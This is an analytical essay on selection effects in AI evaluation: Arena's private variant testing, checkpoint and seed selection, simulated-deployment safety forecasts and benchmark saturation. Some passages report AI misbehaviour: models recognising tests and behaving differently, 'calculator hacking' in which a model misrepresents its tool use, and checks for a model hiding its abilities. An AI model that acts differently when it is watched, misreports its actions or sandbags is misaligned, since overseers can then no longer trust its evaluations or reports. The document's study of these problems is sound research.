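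To estimate how much harm this blindness might do, Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period, or epoch. At first, under 6 per cent of shipped changes are harmful, meaning that they bring users no benefit or make things worse. This is below the promised maximum of 10 per cent. From the seventh epoch, each point of improvement on the evaluation beyond the first two lowers the expected benefit to users by 0.08 points. This could happen if people had begun to design changes to score well on the evaluation. The evaluation scores look no different, and the company still ships about 19 changes per epoch, but 31 per cent of them are now harmful.

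The company could try to detect the failure by watching for surprising results in the A/B tests it still runs. In the simulation, a monitor that did this detected the failure in only 1.7 per cent of runs, and in 4.7 per cent it raised a false alarm before anything had gone wrong. Some of the affected changes still reach an A/B test, because measurement noise can turn a true gain above two points into a measured gain below 2.94, but they change the results too little to stand out.

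Schultzberg's remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. The company still releases each audited change, but keeps some users on the old version for comparison. If the model is right, audited changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and a series of worse results sets off an alarm. When the company audited 40 per cent of would-be releases, the alarm detected the failure in 96 per cent of runs, at a median of 3.5 epochs after it began. At about eight audits per epoch, that median amounts to fewer than 30 audited changes. Before the failure, the false alarm rate was 2.5 per cent.

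After the alarm, the company returned to A/B testing, which reduced the number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 per run to 23. Using the audit results only to re-estimate the line, without an alarm, reduced it to 31. Adjusting the threshold could not have kept the promise at that point, because even the safest evaluation gain now carried a 21 per cent risk of harm.

These detection rates are for one sudden, fairly large failure at a company with plenty of changes to audit. A gradual decline would probably take longer to find. The proof is more general than the simulation because it doesn't depend on how the failure happens.

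### When a random release is too dangerous

Schultzberg suggests that a company might also audit some of the changes it would otherwise reject. With a support agent, this means a few customers get worse answers. But a developer that has withheld a model because it might help someone attack a power grid can't release it to a random sample of users to see whether the test was right, because one such release could do more harm than the data could justify.

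The simulated company avoided this by auditing only the candidates that passed. These audits can reveal that a gate is letting harmful candidates through, which is the worse mistake for dangerous capabilities. They give no information about whether the gate is too strict, so a developer could withhold harmless models for years without finding out.

There are also far fewer large model releases than product changes. Suppose a developer releases ten models and none causes a catastrophe. If each had a 26 per cent chance of causing one, all ten would still pass without incident about one time in twenty, so the clean record rules out very little. Keeping some users on the old model for comparison doesn't help when the victims of an attack are not users.

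Staged access reveals some outcomes before general release. The 20 or so organisations that first received GPT-5.6 could well have discovered, for example, that it made expensive mistakes in long programming tasks. But choosing trusted partners selects among users, and it excludes the people most likely to misuse the model. Those people are also excluded when a developer withholds a model but its own staff use it every day. Admitting a small, gradually growing share of ordinary users at random would show more representative use, and for common, reversible errors this seems clearly better than a list of approved customers. For catastrophic misuse, it would only reduce the number of people who could attempt it.

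A developer can also try to estimate the outcomes without releasing the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers do this. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The candidate model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about which tools it used. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

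Models can often recognise conventional tests and may then behave differently. The simulation has a clear advantage here because it is harder to distinguish from real use. When asked to distinguish tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

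The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84 per cent of the time. On the disallowed-content categories, where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 92 per cent of cases and the prompts in 54 per cent.

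Predicted and actual frequencies also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model. Some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model, which would raise the correlation even if the simulation couldn't predict how models differ. A better test is to compare the simulation with a forecast of no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the outcomes, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did better on larger changes, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

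The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but there were 35.2, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

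People outside the company can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older chatbots. Estimates based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders would still need access to the candidate model, which they don't have if the model is withheld.

Rare disasters are harder to simulate than everyday misbehaviour. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this would not help with a danger that arises only when people use a new ability, because nobody used that ability in the old conversations.

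Simulated deployment at least gives an estimate for withheld models, which have no real outcomes to measure. The accuracy of those estimates is unknown, because Williams and colleagues could compare forecasts with real use only for models that OpenAI had released. A model that a developer withholds for its unusual abilities is likely to differ more from its predecessors than the released models did from theirs, and people would probably use it for things that the old conversations do not contain.

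## Variants tested in private and dropped

Developers drop most candidates because they trained several similar models and preferred another one, not because the candidates were dangerous. Sometimes they compare the candidates on a public leaderboard, where the public scores them but sees only the winner's result.

The best-known case is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rate each model. Developers can enter unreleased models under made-up names, so a visitor might vote for "kronus" or "goblin" without learning who built it. Once a variant has enough votes, Arena tells the developer the variant's score and removes it from the site. The developer can then release the highest-scoring variant without disclosing the others.

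### The 27 Meta variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how common this was. They had records of about two million votes, but Arena removes private tests from the data it releases. So from January to March 2025, they ran a script that collected 5,864 match-ups on the site and asked the models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models gave answers that pointed to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Ten more appeared to come from Google and seven from Amazon. A separate leaderboard for tasks with images had another 16 from Meta.

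These counts are estimates, because a model's reply about who made it can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers assigned two of the 27 to Meta based on a single reply from each. They also had no access to the variants' scores, so they could estimate roughly how many variants Meta tested but could not show that the one it published had scored highest.

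Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena, so they could run a live experiment. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

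Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer whose variants have an average rating of 1,200. Testing 20 of them in private raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The paper's list of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the simulation. In its public reply, Arena called claims of 100 points or more a significant overstatement and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

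### What a rating point means

Arena calculates its ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model a strength β. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A)).

Arena estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It then multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A model 400 points ahead of another should win ten times for every loss. A 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the time, and an 11-point lead means winning less than 52 per cent of the time.

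A model's raw win rate depends on which opponents it faced, and the Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. If A beats B in 64 per cent of votes, and B beats C equally often, Bradley-Terry places A 200 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if the two have never been compared.

Visitors would hardly notice an 11-point difference, but it can change a model's rank. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model had a win rate of 58 per cent against the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place.

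A vote between two evenly matched models is like a coin toss, so ratings contain noise. Singh and colleagues calculate that after n such votes the noise has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They did overlap, because each extended about 21 points either way and the scores were only 17 points apart. If these were 95 per cent intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena's measurement was therefore working normally, but a developer who published only the higher-scoring copy would still have ranked several places higher than with the other.

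### Voting luck and real differences

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators criticised the original simulation for drawing scores from a normal distribution and never using the Bradley-Terry model. They wrote that the result depended entirely on the width of the distribution the researchers chose. The operators' own simulation started from real Arena data and entered up to 50 identical variants, and they called the resulting gain negligible.

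The published version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. Simulating the votes probably matters less than how widely the variants' scores are spread, because after thousands of votes the noise in a Bradley-Terry rating is close to normal. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above their average, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only 6.3, so nearly all the rest of the spread has to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

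Arena left those differences out of its simulation. With noise alone, the expected maximum of 50 draws is about 14 points above the average, not far from Arena's figure of 11.

The next table shows the expected gain from publishing the best of 27 variants. In the "differing" columns, the variants' real appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration.

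| Votes per variant | Identical variants: gain, all luck | Differing variants: total gain | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 12,000 | 6 | 40 | 39 | 1 |

More votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between the variants. The larger those differences are, the less luck affects which variant wins. Voters prefer the published variant by the amount that remains, so that part is not a measurement error, and Arena reasonably says that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues, however, count the whole gain as selection bias and stress that it does not disappear even with unlimited votes.

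Both arguments depend on how much variants really differ, which is poorly known. After subtracting the noise, the 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points. But this estimate comes from one pair of models, and the researchers describe the two scores as the extremes of what they obtained, so 24 may well be too high.

A variant can also win more votes without being better at much else. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

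Singh and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained one model on different mixtures of data, which improved it a great deal on one kind of prompt and not at all on another. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a live rating would rise.

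The formula for incidental selection estimates how much of the published variant's lead carries over to other tasks. In the 3,000-vote case, the variant's true appeal to voters is 1.9 standard deviations above its siblings' average. If appeal has a correlation of 0.3 with skill at another task, the variant's expected lead on that task is about 0.6 standard deviations.

### When some developers test more than others

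Suppose the differing variants in the table come from many developers, each variant gets 3,000 votes, and the developers' averages also have a standard deviation of 20 points. The spread of published ratings then depends on how many variants each developer tests.

| Who tests 27 variants | Rise in average published rating | Standard deviation of published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one variant each) | 0 | 29 |
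| Everybody | 42 | 23 |
| One developer in ten | 4 | 31 |
| Half of them | 21 | 33 |

Private testing narrows the spread of scores if all developers do it equally. If only some do, they gain an average of 42 points over the rest, which widens the overall spread by more than the narrowing within their own group reduces it. A wide spread on a leaderboard is therefore not evidence that developers published every variant they tested.

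Unequal testing also distorts the ranking. Suppose two developers' variants are equally good on average, but one developer publishes the best of 27 and the other publishes its only variant. Each of the 28 variants is equally likely to have the highest score, so the first developer wins 27 times out of 28. This holds even if all 28 variants are identical and their scores differ only because they received different votes, although the winning margin will then be small.

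Developers seem to test very different numbers of private variants. Singh and colleagues found 27 from Meta on Arena, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Arena denies any favouritism and says that large developers submit more models because they build more. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* counts 10,019 public submissions from 1,663 organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. About a third of the organisations submitted a single model, and 3.2 per cent submitted at least 27.

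Variants of one model tend to get the same items right on fixed questions, so much of the chance error in their scores is shared. The same study calculates that, for judging whether a lead is convincing, 27 variants can be equivalent to as few as 5 or as many as 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. On Arena, each variant collects its own votes, so the noise should be closer to independent.

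Developers can benefit from luck even without hiding anything. Hays and colleagues prove that entering an extra copy of a model can raise a developer's chance of having the top-ranked model, because the copy gets its own set of votes. They call this the lottery-ticket effect. Their remedy is to have developers rank their own entries in advance. If the votes produce a different order, all the entries involved get the lowest of their scores. A second copy then gives the developer almost no advantage, because if the copy ranked lower gets a lucky high score, that score is reduced to the other copy's.

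This would not stop private testing, since a developer could still choose among variants before entering one. Hays and colleagues assume that every entry becomes public. The leaderboard study examines how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. Neither gives a new estimate of how many points private testing adds, so the 2025 dispute still depends largely on how much variants differ.

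### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. The 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, sets no maximum number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish the scores of dropped ones. It lets all developers test multiple variants before release, subject to its system's capacity, receive the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased model during testing. The newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is the same on these points.

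Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it completes the test and publishes the score. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. This requirement should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. How quickly these new votes remove the selection error depends on whether Arena still counts the private votes. If it pools the two, an 11-point error from 3,000 private votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.1 points after 27,000. If it counts only the new votes, the selection error disappears at once, but the score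 is noisy until enough votes come in.

Arena has used the second method at least once. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July, the date Anthropic had planned to start restoring access to the model. Arena gave no reason in the changelog.

### Stopping weak runs early

Developers stop training many candidates before they reach a private test, because training is expensive and a run that is doing badly early on often ends badly. In a procedure called *successive halving*, the developer starts many runs with different settings, trains each for a short time and scores them all. The developer then stops the worse half, trains the rest until they have had twice as much training, and scores them again, repeating this until one run is left.

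With eight runs, the developer might score all of them after 1,000 training steps, the best four after 2,000 and the best two after 4,000, then train the winner to 8,000. This takes 20,000 steps in total, compared with 64,000 for training all eight to the end.

In the invented example below, the developer drops variants E, F, G and H after the first round. The example includes their final scores, which the developer would never see.

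| Run | Expected score at 1,000 steps | Measured score at 1,000 steps | Final score if completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 43 | 66 |
| B | 42 | 44 | 64 |
| C | 41 | 41 | 67 |
| D | 37 | 40 | 63 |
| E | 39 | 36 | 72 |
| F | 34 | 35 | 58 |
| G | 33 | 32 | 74 |
| H | 31 | 30 | 52 |

The selection process dropped E and G, the two runs that would have finished best. E was good enough to survive, but chance lowered its test score and raised D's, so D took its place. Testing on more questions would have prevented this. G improved slowly at first, so even a perfectly accurate test at 1,000 steps would have eliminated it. Only a later first cut could have kept it in.

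If the developer completed all eight runs, the final scores would have a mean of 64.5 and a standard deviation of 6.7. The four survivors would have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 1.6. An outsider who saw only those four might conclude that the settings hardly matter, although the scores of all eight span 22 points. The two means are close because the first round removed the two worst runs along with the two best.

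The narrowing is so strong here because runs that start slowly finish with widely different scores, while runs that start fast finish with similar ones. If final scores were equally scattered at every early score, the narrowing would be much weaker: with a correlation of 0.5 between early and final scores, keeping the top half would remove only 16 per cent of the variance in final scores. More noise in the early test would lower that correlation and weaken the narrowing further. A noisy test therefore loses good runs but doesn't by itself make the pool more uniform, which happens because selection favours runs that learn in a similar way.

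A developer could still publish the score of a dropped Arena variant, but a run stopped at 1,000 steps has no final score, and the developer can't tell from its completed runs whether runs that start slowly tend to catch up. It could find out by completing a few of the stopped runs, chosen at random, much as Schultzberg's company audits a random share of its product changes. In the example, completing one more run would take 7,000 steps, with a one-in-two chance that the run is E or G.

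## Keeping one checkpoint from a training run

Even when developers finish a training run, they usually keep only one checkpoint. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each checkpoint is a full copy of the weights that the developer could test or release.

Scores generally rise during a training run, but not smoothly. Each step adjusts the weights to fit a small batch of examples (32 in the fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues), which can worsen the model's answers to other questions. Late in a run, the model may also start to memorise its training examples. Scores can swing more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language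 Models* that one checkpoint can do well on new tasks while another from a nearby step does badly.

### Four rules for choosing

The traditional rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest *validation loss*. This loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the validation set's reference answers, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. But a model can reach the right result in different words from the reference answer, so a checkpoint with a higher loss may solve more problems.

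The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data. The developer can instead have every checkpoint answer the validation questions and keep the most accurate one. A third rule requires no answer key. For each question, the developer finds the answer that most of the run's checkpoints give, then keeps the checkpoint that agrees with these majority answers most often.

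Chang and colleagues compared all four on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each of their 75 original runs had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which suggests that choosing well could matter. But some of that gap is luck. Suppose a run's eleven checkpoints are equally good and are tested on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a mathematics test. If, for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on 15 per cent of the questions, luck alone will put the highest score about 2.4 points above the lowest.

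The next table shows how many percentage points each rule gained over keeping the last checkpoint, on test questions not used to choose the checkpoint. The mathematics columns cover 60 of the runs, and the commonsense columns cover 12 runs that Chang and colleagues trained later to check whether the results held up.

| Rule | Maths, 32 validation examples | Maths, about 310 | Commonsense, 32 | Commonsense, 1,024 |
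|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.38 | −0.96 |
| Highest accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.78 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.12 |

More validation data improved the accuracy rule by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense, but most of that gain only brought it level with keeping the last checkpoint. With 32 examples, choosing by accuracy is close to choosing at random. Under the same 15 per cent assumption, the measured difference between two equally good checkpoints has a standard deviation of 6.8 points on 32 questions and 2.2 points on 310. Extra data helped the loss rule much less in mathematics, probably because the main problem there is that loss is the wrong measure.

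No rule showed a clear gain over the last checkpoint. With the larger validation sets, the 95 per cent interval for the gain from choosing by accuracy was −0.33 to +0.35 points in mathematics and −0.06 to +0.22 in commonsense, so an average gain of half a point looks unlikely in these settings. Such a gain is harder to rule out in a third experiment, which used 1,024 distinct mathematics questions for validation and found a gain of 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34. In mathematics, choosing by accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 set-ups and worse in 10.

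### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

A developer who picks the best checkpoint on a benchmark and then publishes that benchmark score will report a gain even if there is none. Chang and colleagues measured this false gain with a *matched-half test*. They split the test questions at random into two halves, found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared its accuracy on each half with the last checkpoint's. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

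The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it, but by 0.05 points (interval −0.22 to +0.34) on the other half. Chang and colleagues call the difference between these leads *same-item optimism*. It is the winner's curse within a single run. Analysts can split the questions of a whole leaderboard in a similar way.

The size of the false gain is also consistent with it being almost entirely luck. On the full set of questions, the best checkpoint led the last by 0.97 points. If that lead were all noise, halving the number of questions would multiply it by about √2, to 1.37 points, which is close to the observed 1.33.

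Same-item optimism was smaller for the agreement rule, whose lead was 0.28 points on the first half and −0.03 on the second. Some optimism remained because the rule still picks the checkpoint that suits the questions used for selection, even though it doesn't use the correct answers.

The checkpoints in a run did differ in quality, since the loss rule often picked ones that did worse on fresh questions. Most likely, the last checkpoint was usually already among the best, so there was little to gain from searching.

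That may depend on how the runs were set up. Chang and colleagues used training sets of fewer than 3,000 examples, mostly in mathematics, and reduced the step size during each run, which leaves the late checkpoints similar to one another. The largest commercial models go through much longer and more varied training, and the last checkpoint may not be as safe a choice for them.

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence from reinforcement learning, though with models of at most about a billion parameters. They saved ten checkpoints per run and compared several selection rules. Their own rule selects the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the training questions about which the model was least certain. Across three models trained on GSM8K and four tests, choosing by validation reward beat the last checkpoint in 6 of 12 comparisons, and their own rule did so in 8. Most of the differences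 were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so neither result is strong evidence against keeping the last checkpoint.

### Variation between seeds

A developer who repeats a run with the same data and settings will get a different model if the *random seed* changes. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. When a developer publishes one checkpoint from one run, outsiders can't see the variation within the run or between seeds.

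Here are some invented scores for three runs that differ only in their seed.

| Training step | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 61 | 55 | 63 |
| 800 | 64 | 57 | 62 |
| 900 | 62 | 56 | 65 |
| 1,000 (last) | 63 | 58 | 64 |

Within each run, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. To measure the variation between seeds separately, *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends averaging the last few checkpoints of each run and taking the standard deviation of those averages. Here the averages are 62.5, 56.5 and 63.5, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A developer who published all four scores for seed 3 would seem open about the variation, but readers would see a range of 62 to 65 and would not know that the same recipe can also produce 55.

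Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) found this problem after weeks of trying to improve models they had trained to reason in Greek. They had built five more training sets to raise accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe.

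The lowest-scoring run did much worse at logic, and 41 per cent of its answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two runs. The seed therefore partly affected how well the model followed instructions.

The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. To detect a true difference of Δ between two recipes in 90 per cent of experiments, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about

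n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/Δ]²

runs of each recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. These numbers are themselves rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 28.

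Other evidence points to seed effects of several points in small-scale fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a range of language tasks. Scores on three of the tasks with the most variation had standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points across seeds. No seed was reliably better than the others, including 42, which some machine-learning researchers believe is lucky.

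Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities became more alike early in training, then quickly diverged. They later grew more similar again in larger models, but never did in the smallest. Similar probabilities don't guarantee similar benchmark scores, but the result gives reason not to assume that a leading model's score would vary by 7.7 points.

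If seeds really do vary normally with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of three beats the average run by about 3.7 points. Unlike the lead from keeping the luckiest checkpoint, most of this lead should remain on new questions, as with Arena variants that really differ. But the best score overstates what the recipe usually achieves, since someone who follows it once should expect to score 3.7 points less. The spread between developers also narrows. If each publishes its best of three, the part of the standard deviation that comes from seeds falls from 4.4 to 3.3 points.

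The narrowing is stronger if seeds cause occasional failures, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their results that way. Suppose each run has a two-in-three chance of scoring about 76 and otherwise scores about 69. A developer who keeps the best of three runs will publish a low score only when all three fail, which happens one time in 27. Published scores would then make the recipe look far more dependable than it is.

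Seeds also affect testing, because many models pick their words partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the scores of nine models, each tested 20 times, had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Some of the tests were so short that one question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. This variation almost disappears when a model always picks its most probable next token. Three repeats run this way in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) had standard deviations below half a point. All three used the same weights, so they don't show that a retrained model would score the same.

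### Several snapshots in a system card

Large developers test several checkpoints of a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic evaluated multiple snapshots and based its judgment of the model's risks on the release candidates and on trends during training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the same practice. The published scores come mainly from the final snapshot, as with Mythos 5.1, although the card for Mythos Preview also describes some behaviour of earlier snapshots.

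Other system cards name several snapshots or mix them in one sample. *Scope of testing*, part of OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, lists a near-final checkpoint and the version released on 5 December. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check for signs that the model was hiding its abilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without safeguards. A mixed sample covers more of the training run, but a single result for the whole sample can't show whether the snapshots differed.

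Testing many snapshots can also weaken a safety test. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued this about the Claude 4 system card, which describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. If a developer continues until a checkpoint passes enough tests and then releases it, the released model is guaranteed to have passed. Nostalgebraist infers this stopping rule, which the card does not explicitly describe.

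Testing more snapshots makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck, even if the results don't influence training. If each of ten unsafe snapshots independently has a 20 per cent chance of passing, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same questions makes the results more alike and lowers that figure. But training towards those questions can raise the chance of passing without making the model any safer elsewhere.

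### A procedure for reporting the choice

A developer can avoid most of these problems by doing things in a fixed order:

1. Before training, write down the selection rule, which checkpoints will be candidates and how many seeds to run.
2. Choose a checkpoint from each run using validation questions that do not appear in the test.
3. Record the choices, and only then score the checkpoints on the test.
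4. Publish the chosen checkpoint's score next to the last one's, with the range over checkpoints and seeds.

Chang and colleagues followed the first three steps in their commonsense experiment. They fixed the protocol before training 12 new runs, with three seeds for each of four configurations. They used 1,024 validation questions to choose one of ten checkpoints from each run, and made all of these choices before scoring anything on the 4,000 test questions.

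*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which examines how well AI agents can improve other language models, gives a good example of the fourth step. It reports both the last checkpoint and the "Proxy Best" one, with means and standard deviations over three seeds. These are the results for a small model that the agent Claude Code tried to improve:

| Checkpoint | Maths | Science | Medical | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
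| Starting model | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 |
| Last | 58.7 ± 5.6 | 30.1 ± 1.1 | 40.8 ± 1.0 | 22.7 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 1.7 |
| Proxy Best | 61.0 ± 1.7 | 33.3 ± 2.7 | 43.7 ± 2.7 | 24.5 ± 0.9 | 71.9 ± 2.0 |

Here the chosen checkpoint scored higher than the last in all five subjects, by 2.3 points on average, so keeping the last one is not always best. The five results come from the same three runs, which makes them weaker evidence than five separate experiments. When a second agent, Codex, did the same job, the two rows were identical.

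Claude Code's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in the "Proxy Best" row and 5.6 points at the end of the same three runs. If only the "Proxy Best" row had been reported, the scores would have looked fairly stable.

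## Telling selection from ceiling effects and real convergence

The best models from rival developers also have similar scores. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the top four were spread over about 97 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this narrowing means that the leader's expected win rate against the fourth-placed model fell from 64 to 53 per cent.

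Other gaps were also small. The top US model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 2.7 per cent. That percentage means little, because Arena adds an arbitrary constant to every rating. A 39-point lead corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of votes. The lead of closed models over downloadable ones grew instead, from 7 points in August 2024 to 49.

Private testing probably explains little of the narrowing at the top. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of published ratings fell by about a fifth when every developer published its best of 27 variants. The gap among the top four fell by more than three-quarters within a year, and Meta was already testing 27 variants at the start of that period. Selection could explain the change only if it had become much stricter during that time.

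But looking only at the top four is also a form of selection. Ratings ran from 1,335 to 1,503 among the eight developers that Stanford HAI charted. The leaders also move closer together when more developers compete. If the ratings of developers' best models follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between first and fourth place is 1.27 standard deviations with eight developers and 0.95 with twenty.

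Close scores can have several causes, which predict different things:

| Cause | What an analyst should find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Scores spread out when the dropped candidates are added |
| An easy test | The same models score further apart on harder questions |
| Shared methods | Models from different developers make the same mistakes, and their full candidate pools are also alike |
| Selective reporting | Gaps widen when someone runs every model on the same tests |

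Selection, ceiling effects and real convergence can occur together. For example, if developers all choose variants using the same easy benchmark, both selection and the ceiling narrow the spread of published scores.

### When the test is too easy

On an easy test, even a large difference in skill changes few answers. Suppose one model's odds of solving any question are four times another's. On a test where the weaker model solves half the questions, the stronger one solves 80 per cent. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 95 per cent, the stronger one solves 98.7 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to less than 4 although neither model has changed.

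Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* if its top models are statistically tied close to the highest achievable score, and *stagnated* if they are tied well below it. In the professional tests that Stanford HAI reviewed, such as tax and corporate finance, scores ranged from 60 to 90 per cent and the top 15 models were as little as 3 points apart. A ceiling is unlikely to explain a tie at 60 per cent unless many of the questions that models still get wrong are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the most frequently failed tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

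They also calculate a saturation index for 60 benchmarks. If Δ is the gap between the first and fifth models and SE is its standard error, the index is

exp(−(Δ/SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top five scores is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. But the index measures only how close the top five scores are, so a high value could also mean that progress has stalled.

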